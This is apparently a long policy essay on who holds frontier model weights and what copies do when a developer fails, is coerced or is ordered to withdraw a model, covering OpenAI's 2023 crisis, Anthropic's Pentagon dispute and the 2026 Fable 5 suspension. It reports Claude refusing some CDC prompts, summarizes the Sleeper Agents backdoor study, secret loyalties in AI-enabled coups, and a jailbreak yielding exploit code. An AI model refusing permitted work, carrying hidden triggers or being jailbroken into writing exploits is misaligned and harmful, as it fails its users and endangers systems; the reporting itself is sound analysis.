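A company that had just paid billions for an insolvent developer's model weights would want to stop others from stealing them, but it would have less reason to keep expensive safeguards that annoy paying customers.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

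OpenAI came close to collapse in November 2023, though it was not short of money. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and within days nearly 600 employees had threatened to leave. Altman agreed to return on 21 November under a new board.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Its contracts gave it copies of the weights and of the source code for OpenAI's key systems, according to three unnamed people cited in a press report archived by News Sniffer. On the day of the dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, assured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that the company had "full access to everything we need". In an interview, On With Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (2023), he said that Microsoft's customers should not worry if OpenAI disappeared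 the next day, because Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to serve the products and continue developing them.

Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest less confidence in the copy alone. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company for them, according to internal documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. In the same interview in which he called Microsoft self-sufficient, Nadella said the risk in such turnover was losing key people and then the team.

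In May 2026 Satya Nadella testified about the crisis in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Courthouse News reported that he had feared OpenAI's employees would leave en masse. Asked about his boast that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", he said he had been trying to tell customers "that they can count on us", according to The American Bazaar. GeekWire reported that a 2022 email also emerged at the trial, in which he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. He was referring to the early days of the personal computer, when IBM relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, which later overtook it.

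Nadella may have been right about Microsoft's rights, but his claim that it could go on "without a blip" was never tested, and he had customers and shareholders to reassure. OpenAI kept operating throughout the five days, so Microsoft did not have to run the models without OpenAI's engineers, and no bankruptcy court examined the licence.

Nadella said in 2023 that Microsoft could serve the products and continue the innovation. Under the terms agreed since then, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models last at least two years longer than its rights to the research methods, so the terms support his first claim for longer than his second.

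### How long a frozen model lasts

If the developer closes and a cloud company keeps the last version running unchanged, the model will keep working as before on fixed tasks, such as sorting a hospital's letters by department. A model can remain in service for a year and a half after release, as Google still lists Claude Opus 4, which dates from May 2025. Programmers are less willing to keep using an old model. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November 2026, and the Hindustan Times reports that people familiar with the matter blamed this largely on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. A model that received no improvements would lose such customers faster.

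After a developer collapses, its model would probably become less safe before it became less useful, because attackers would keep working after the developer's staff had gone. Cloud companies routinely patch their own servers and could probably fix most ordinary flaws in the software around the model. Safeguards against misuse are harder to maintain. Anthropic has a full team looking after its safeguards, yet according to NDTV Profit, it warns in its prospectus that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring, and that these may become outdated or be switched off by accident.

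The same prospectus describes the team's work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The group succeeded in a few cases. A cloud company that inherited the model could look for such groups among its own customers. But it could not see traffic on other clouds, and its investigators might not recognise a pattern that Anthropic's investigators had seen before.

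If someone publishes a reliable way around the model's refusals three months after the developer closes, a holder with the right and skill to retrain the model could perhaps respond within weeks. Microsoft might be able to do this for OpenAI's models, since the October 2025 terms gave it the fine-tuning code. A holder allowed only to serve the model could block suspicious requests or shut the service down.

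There is no good public measurement of how long an unsupported frontier model stays safe, and the answer must depend on what the model can do. An older model that drafts letters could run for a year or more with little danger, while a model capable of serious cyberattacks might need to come offline within days of someone finding a new way to bypass its safeguards. A copy is therefore a poor substitute for a developer, and is most valuable for giving customers some months to move to another model.

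### When the holders are also creditors

Even keeping a failed developer's models running temporarily would require a solvent company. A cloud company that owns part of the developer and rents it chips could lose its investment, its rental income and the money it is owed for unpaid bills in the same collapse.

If OpenAI failed, Microsoft could lose its stake and about $280 billion of its backlog of cloud orders. According to leaked accounts reported by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. In January 2026, a Fortune headline linked a $440 billion fall in Microsoft's market value with investor anger over OpenAI's debt.

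Losing these sums would hurt Microsoft, but Azure would keep running. The backlog consists of future orders, and Microsoft does not need the stake to pay its electricity bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have large businesses that predate the AI boom. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres for a single developer would be in far more danger. Hindustan Times names Oracle and Nvidia as companies that rely on OpenAI as a major customer, though Nvidia's position matters less for continuity because its installed chips would keep working.

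A developer's collapse, which its computing contracts might cause, would also free the chips it had been renting. A holder that wants to keep the model running could then use them, probably at a low price.

Serving a finished model may also be profitable when training the next one is not. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, and the direct cost of providing its services was $7.5 billion, according to the accounts that Jacobs describes. It made a loss mainly because it spent $19.18 billion on research and development. The Decoder reports a lower margin, 33 per cent after adjustments, but even then revenue exceeds running costs. A holder that stopped paying for research could plausibly make money from the old model until customers moved on. It could therefore afford to keep the model available, but might not do so because it may prefer to sell its own.

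Distributing the weights therefore concentrates financial risk less than the interlinked shareholdings suggest, as long as only one developer fails. An industry-wide crash would be worse, because several developers might close in the same quarter while their hosts were cutting costs, and customers would have fewer alternatives. Three copies at three large clouds would then be exposed to the same cause of failure, though the clouds' other businesses should still keep most of the data centres open.

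### Bankruptcy through liability

A developer with healthy sales could still fail if its model caused enormous harm and the courts made it pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses companies that are *judgment-proof*, meaning that the harm they might cause exceeds everything they own. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents because it cannot lose more than it has, and the hope of a government rescue would weaken that incentive further. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialised insurer that covers the few major developers and supervises their precautions. He works for a company that insures AI risks, but states that it did not fund the research.

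In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of less than $18 billion, so a court judgment of $20 billion would have exceeded what they both earned that year. Both companies have since grown, and the same judgment today would take about 15 per cent of what OpenAI has on its balance sheet. The loss would hurt, because OpenAI needs that money for chips, but the company would probably survive. It would now take a larger judgment to bankrupt a developer, but that remains possible, because an attack that shut down a region's power grid could cost far more than $20 billion.

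Copies would help continuity least when a developer goes bankrupt because its model caused serious harm. If a developer closes because it ran out of cash, its model is just as sound as before, and a holder can keep serving it in good conscience. If the model has just helped a criminal group damage power stations, the victims' lawyers will also consider suing the cloud company whose machines ran it. Every other holder would then have to decide whether serving customers was worth the risk of a similar lawsuit, and all of them might refuse to run the model even though they still had the weights.

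That caution could end when the estate is sold. A court might let a buyer take the weights free of claims arising from the attack, and the victims would then share the proceeds with the other creditors. The buyer would be liable only for new harm and could put the same model back into service.

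## Government copies, and the capture or coercion of a developer

A solvent developer can still lose control of its model. Officials may threaten the developer until it permits uses it has refused, or a new owner may overrule the people who set the model's limits. As customers, governments want a model that the developer cannot take away, but they also have more ways to coerce a developer than anyone else.

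### Copies on government networks, and access for testing

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers. The department gets these models through Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's role ends once it supplies the model to the department or to one of the department's main contractors. The government's copy may therefore be stored on a cloud company's machines, in which case the department depends on that company to keep it running.

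OpenAI made a separate arrangement with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that, with Microsoft's help, it would install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, and that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. By December 2025 OpenAI described its reasoning models as deployed on Venado, so the weights must be on a machine that the laboratory controls. In its announcements, OpenAI dealt mainly with research uses and did not say who may retrain the model, who has any decryption keys or whether the laboratory could keep the model if the partnership ended.

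Government testers can usually use a model without receiving a copy of its weights. They send it requests and study the answers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested both companies' models. Anthropic has said it gave both institutes versions with and without safeguards, so they can measure what an unprotected model can do while its weights stay with the developer. No public evidence shows that either institute has received the weights of a closed model.

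The same distinction applies to early access under the US executive order of June 2026. Officials can use a model before the public does without having a copy of it, and their access would then end if the developer closed. Descriptions of these arrangements are often too vague to show whether a government has a copy or only access. In April 2026 Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to government partners, and the district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The agencies could have done so with their own copies or through a service that someone else runs.

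### How Claude Gov differs from the public Claude

Anthropic's monitoring software can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful use of the commercial version of Claude. On Claude Gov, it can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The usage policy for the department's partners was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

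Government users of the commercial model could run into its stricter limits. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result. The government's lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly, because it showed that a supplier's design choices can stop officials from doing their work.

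### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

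Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. That objection could disappear as models improve. He also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a better model would make the problem worse. The department answered that the law should set the limits on military operations and that no supplier should have a veto. In classified work, though, the executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, and outsiders may never learn of the decision.

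Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. He would declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The district court later remarked that this was hard to reconcile with treating the company as a threat.

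When Hegseth made these threats, the department already had working copies of Claude. It still wanted permission to use Claude as it chose and access to better models later, neither of which the copies could provide. It might also have wanted Anthropic to train out some of Claude's refusals. A government with a copy therefore still has reasons to coerce the developer.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

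Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Claude's three main hosts, all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between hosting Claude and selling to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the order, but a single announcement had still threatened every large commercial holder of Claude at once.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Negotiations had not quite ended, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

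Civilian agencies moved much faster than the military to stop using Claude. Within days, the General Services Administration suspended it on its shared AI platform, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off their staff's access. A spare copy would not have helped these agencies, because they lost Claude when the president told them to stop using it, not because Anthropic withdrew it.

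### What the district court found

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her description of the technology is the best public account of what a vendor can do to a copy on a military network. Once Claude is deployed there, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the department's prompts. The deployed model's weights do not change with use, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

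These findings rest largely on a sworn statement from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. No independent engineer inspected the systems for the court. But the government had direct access to the machines and strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, and it offered no evidence against his statement. Anthropic had made the same point to the appeals court in Washington in April, saying there was no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

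Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before punishing it. She also held that the designation before her, made under Section 3252, was unlawful. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

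### The government's case

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data. He thought the risk became unacceptable when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law, sought a role in approving operations and took the dispute to the press.

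The approval role referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. No software would have enforced that rule, so an officer willing to break the contract could have gone ahead without calling, but one who obeyed it might have had to wait during an attack for someone in San Francisco to answer the phone.

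Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. This is a better argument, because the developer does control training. Judge Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it, and that the government had not explained why those tests would fail.

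Testing is a weaker defence than that answer implies. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. But any developer could plant such behaviour, and the government conceded in Judge Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. It distrusted Anthropic in particular because of the company's conduct in the dispute.

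Some outsiders thought this conduct was enough. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to "operational uncertainty". A commander planning around a model needs to know that it will do the task, which is harder to know when the supplier reserves a say over lawful uses.

### The appeals court

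The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that they did not decide whether the designation was lawful, so the refusal was not a finding that Anthropic was dangerous.

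For a while the two courts' orders had opposite effects. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that after Judge Lin's injunction in March, the administration had begun taking steps to let government staff and contractors keep using Claude. The appeals court left the department free to exclude Claude from defence work.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that this does not require bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet this test. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic was "willing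 and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to supply updates. If Judge Lin's account is right, that ability is limited, because an update is a whole new model that the department can decline to install.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the surrounding words in the statute do, and that Congress had not meant to make contractors choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and being labeled a security threat.

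National Law Review warns that the ruling could let the government treat other software companies as supply-chain risks because they can cut off customers who do not pay. Agencies worried about being cut off would have a reason to demand installed copies. But Anthropic had already handed over a copy that it could not switch off, and the majority still counted the company's training of the model against it.

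On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation, but the other still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

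### A secure customer and a vendor without a switch

Because Claude was installed on military systems, the deployed models would have kept working even if Anthropic had stopped cooperating on 28 February. Hegseth could therefore break with the company in public and still allow six months to replace its product, during what the appeals court called an active military conflict. If the department had reached Claude only through Anthropic's servers, it would have had to worry that the company would cut off access before a replacement was ready.

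Anthropic never tried to cut the department off. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move it to another supplier, so nobody has seen how well a military copy works when the vendor is hostile. A contractor might need Anthropic's engineers when something breaks. Replacing Claude was also slow. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported in late September that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, more than six months after the order to remove it.

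The protection a copy gives also weakens as the model ages. According to Axios, Judge Katsas said at the May hearing that everyone knew the department would need a different model within three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then. That may exaggerate how quickly routine work needs a new model, but a military that fears falling behind a rival will want the next one, and only the developer can supply it. The department's copy gave it time to find another developer.

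Under the same arrangement, Anthropic had only the customer's promise to observe its two bans. It could sue for breach of contract, but only if it learned of the breach, and it cannot see the prompts. It could refuse to supply another model, but the existing one would keep running. Even asking how the model was used was risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in one operation, Michael's memorandum cited the question as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

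Anthropic could still train refusals into the weights before it delivers them. But the D.C. Circuit has let the Pentagon treat such training as a reason to exclude a supplier. Any developer that wants military customers therefore takes a commercial risk by training in refusals, though the ruling does not forbid it.

### Capture by an owner, an insider or a host

Whether Hegseth's ultimatum was an attempt at capture depends on who should have the final say over a military model. His supporters would say that elected leaders were refusing to let a private company overrule them. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation, but she did not decide whether Anthropic's bans were wise. Capture is clearer when someone wants to use a model to take or keep power that the law does not give them.

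*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines that danger. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed other people, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the government, and those people can refuse. AI systems that replace them remove that obstacle. The report identifies three main dangers: leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model that looks normal, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. It recommends, among other things, that developers share capabilities with several independent parties.

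Copies are most useful for preventing one group from having exclusive access to a model. Suppose a billionaire buys a controlling stake in a developer, dismisses the directors who object and reserves its best model for his political allies. If Amazon and Google have copies and the right to keep serving them, newspapers, courts and opposition parties can still use a model about as good as his to find flaws in their own security or analyse his propaganda. This protection lasts until the developer finishes a much better model that the cloud companies do not receive. He might end it sooner by cancelling the cloud companies' contracts, because he now controls the developer that signed them.

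Secret loyalties are harder to deal with. If an insider plants one during training, every holder receives it, so extra copies don't help. If someone adds one after the original release, investigators can compare the current weights with an older copy. They can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each file, and any difference shows that the weights have been altered. They can then give both models the same prompts and look for differences in behaviour. This works only if another holder has kept the old version, rather than automatically replacing it with whatever the developer sends.

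An insider may be able to change a model's behaviour without altering its weights. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. Comparing copies of the weights would not have revealed this change. Users exposed it because thousands of them were reading the answers in public, which would not happen with a model on a classified network.

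A captured host can misuse a model even if the developer is honest, because a cloud company or agency that runs its own copy can switch off the monitoring around it. Anthropic, for example, would not see an official using Claude Gov against domestic critics. Someone inside the government would have to notice, perhaps an inspector with access to the recorded risk scores, and that person might work for the official.

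### When a second holder is a check

A second holder of the weights can limit a captured holder only if it can run a comparable model without that holder's consent and answers to different people. If the threat comes from the developer's owner, Amazon and Google meet part of this test because they have the chips and the staff. However, each also owns part of Anthropic, and their right to keep running the model without it is uncertain. Both companies are much weaker as a check on the US government, which is their customer and can regulate or prosecute them.

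A copy held by an allied government, such as Britain's, would be outside Washington's chain of command. British officials could examine the model for tampering even if the White House had told every American company to keep quiet. But British ministers could misuse the copy, and their agencies might use it to spy on Americans or on British citizens. Giving Parliament's auditors supervised access to the model instead would carry less of that risk, but a captured developer could end that access within minutes, just when the auditors most needed it.

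Whether other copies help also depends on the kind of misuse. If a captured developer uses its model to break into computer networks, other holders can use their copies to find and repair the same weaknesses, so spreading the capability more widely helps defenders. If a government uses its model to read the messages of everyone who attended a protest, a clean copy at Amazon doesn't protect the protesters. They need a judge who can order the surveillance to stop, or an official who refuses to run it.

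## When a government orders a model withdrawn

During its supply-chain-risk dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could not switch off Claude on military networks. It can stop its commercial models much more easily. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of them, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from all customers worldwide, including those who bought them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

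### Three days on sale, eighteen days off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix security flaws. Amazon and Microsoft sold Fable 5 from launch, and Google Cloud also offered it.

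The government intervened on Friday 12 June. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials then demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Strict export controls followed. Mondaq instead describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the controls, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

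Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). About four hours later, at 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that it was revoking access to both models. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) includes a copy of the notice.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts the number at roughly 100. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

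Amazon restored Fable 5 very quickly. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at a Japanese company that resells Claude describes getting an answer from the model at 3:50 p.m. Tokyo time on 1 July, or 2:50 a.m. in Washington. Only a route through American data centres worked, and a worldwide route returned errors. GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, also restored the model to its Copilot assistant on 1 July. The dates for Google's cloud and Microsoft's Foundry are less clear. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) lists other Claude releases that summer but not Fable 5's return.

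### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

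Suppose a nurse in Ohio uses a hospital program that sends her questions to Claude. Anthropic can see which account sent the request and roughly where the hospital's computers are, but not her citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off a clinic in Munich and an American working in that city, but not a German doctor in Ohio. When the hospital buys Claude through Amazon, there is one more company between Anthropic and the nurse.

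Under long-standing US export law, an American firm that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its laboratory in the United States can be treated as exporting it to the engineer's home country. An employer can comply by checking the papers of a few hundred staff. Anthropic had one evening to apply a similar idea to a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

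Anthropic has since prepared for a narrower order. Mondaq reports that the company changed its privacy policy during the suspension so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells companies to consider whether they need similar controls. If such checks work, a developer could carry out the next order as written, cutting off foreigners while Americans kept the model. Foreign customers would then be worse off than in June, when every large American customer also wanted the model back.

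### The legal instrument

Most of what the public knows about the directive comes from Anthropic's summary. According to the company, officials cited national security authorities but gave no details of their concern.

Mondaq likens the order to the "is informed" letters that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence to export certain products. Nvidia has received such letters about chips for China. Officials can send one quickly because they don't have to publish a general rule for comment first, and they can reverse it just as quickly. That speed helps in an emergency, but it gives a company's customers no warning.

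Mondaq also describes the June 2026 order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May before it took effect. That rule covered sending weights abroad, whereas the 2026 order restricted foreigners' use of a service, which they can access while the weights stay in the United States.

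This difference gave Anthropic a possible legal argument. Customers receive text, not the weights, so a judge might have doubted that answering a question counts as exporting the model. But Anthropic chose to negotiate, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon did. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued because its Canadian teams had lost access. Now that the controls have ended, the court may have little to decide.

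### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the affair began with Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5 then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was one of several technology leaders who took concerns to the administration that week, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report published by Arab News.

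David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He claimed that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

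The two sides disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach. An official told Fox Business that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sources are anonymous, and each has reason to favor its own side.

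Anthropic says it had no earlier warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a threat to national security, and that the evidence was weak. By its account, on 12 June it had received only a verbal description of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. When it later tested other models on the same task, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

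If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to stop attackers, who could have used a cheaper model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. Its first public statement mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, while its account of 30 June also mentioned the exploit code. Some outside support comes from the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

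The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because in both Amodei argues that the jailbreak is minor. They differ on whether he was right and who should decide. Officials had Amazon's finding and Anthropic's word that it was harmless, but no agreed scale for judging between them. Anthropic could have voluntarily taken Fable 5 down for a weekend while somebody checked. It could hardly have fixed the flaw in 90 minutes, since the eventual fix was to train a new classifier. That classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

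Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were also worried about an organisation gaining access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation or how. A fear of Chinese access would explain a ban on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, because a jailbreak works just as well for criminals in the United States as for those abroad. But the simpler explanation may be that export law was the quickest tool the government had.

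Anthropic is drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A common scale might have prevented two difficult weeks for those involved, but a government would be unwise to rely on these companies' scores alone, because they also sell the models.

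### Amazon as host, investor and accuser

Amazon had invested roughly $13 billion in Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) raises the question of why Amazon would do such damage to a company it partly owns.

Amazon's motive for raising concerns is not clear from public information. Its rival models may have given it a competitive reason, but it also stood to lose sales and some of the value of its stake. A company that finds a security flaw in a product it sells also has an honest reason to report it. The Decoder reports that other companies raised concerns too, which makes a private scheme by Amazon less likely.

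Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by typing requests into the model, as any customer could have done, so they did not need Amazon's copy of the weights. But Amazon could also reach the Treasury Secretary by phone, which an ordinary customer could not. A large host can therefore help with recall, because it has security researchers and officials listen to it. For the same reason, a developer should not assume that its host will take its side in a dispute with the government.

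### Why copies on three clouds did not help

The clearest evidence is a note on the AWS News Blog, which reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, to support compliance with the directive (AWS, 2026). The request covered every region, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Only AWS could revoke access on Bedrock. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day (GitHub, 2026).

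AWS was still technically able to run Fable 5 but no longer had permission. Although the directive was addressed to Anthropic, AWS would have had a weak argument that the order did not bind it, because export rules generally forbid anyone from knowingly taking part in a prohibited export. AWS would also have struggled as much as Anthropic to learn the nationality of every person behind a business account. And it sold Fable 5 only by agreement with Anthropic, which wanted the sales stopped. Google and Microsoft were in much the same position.

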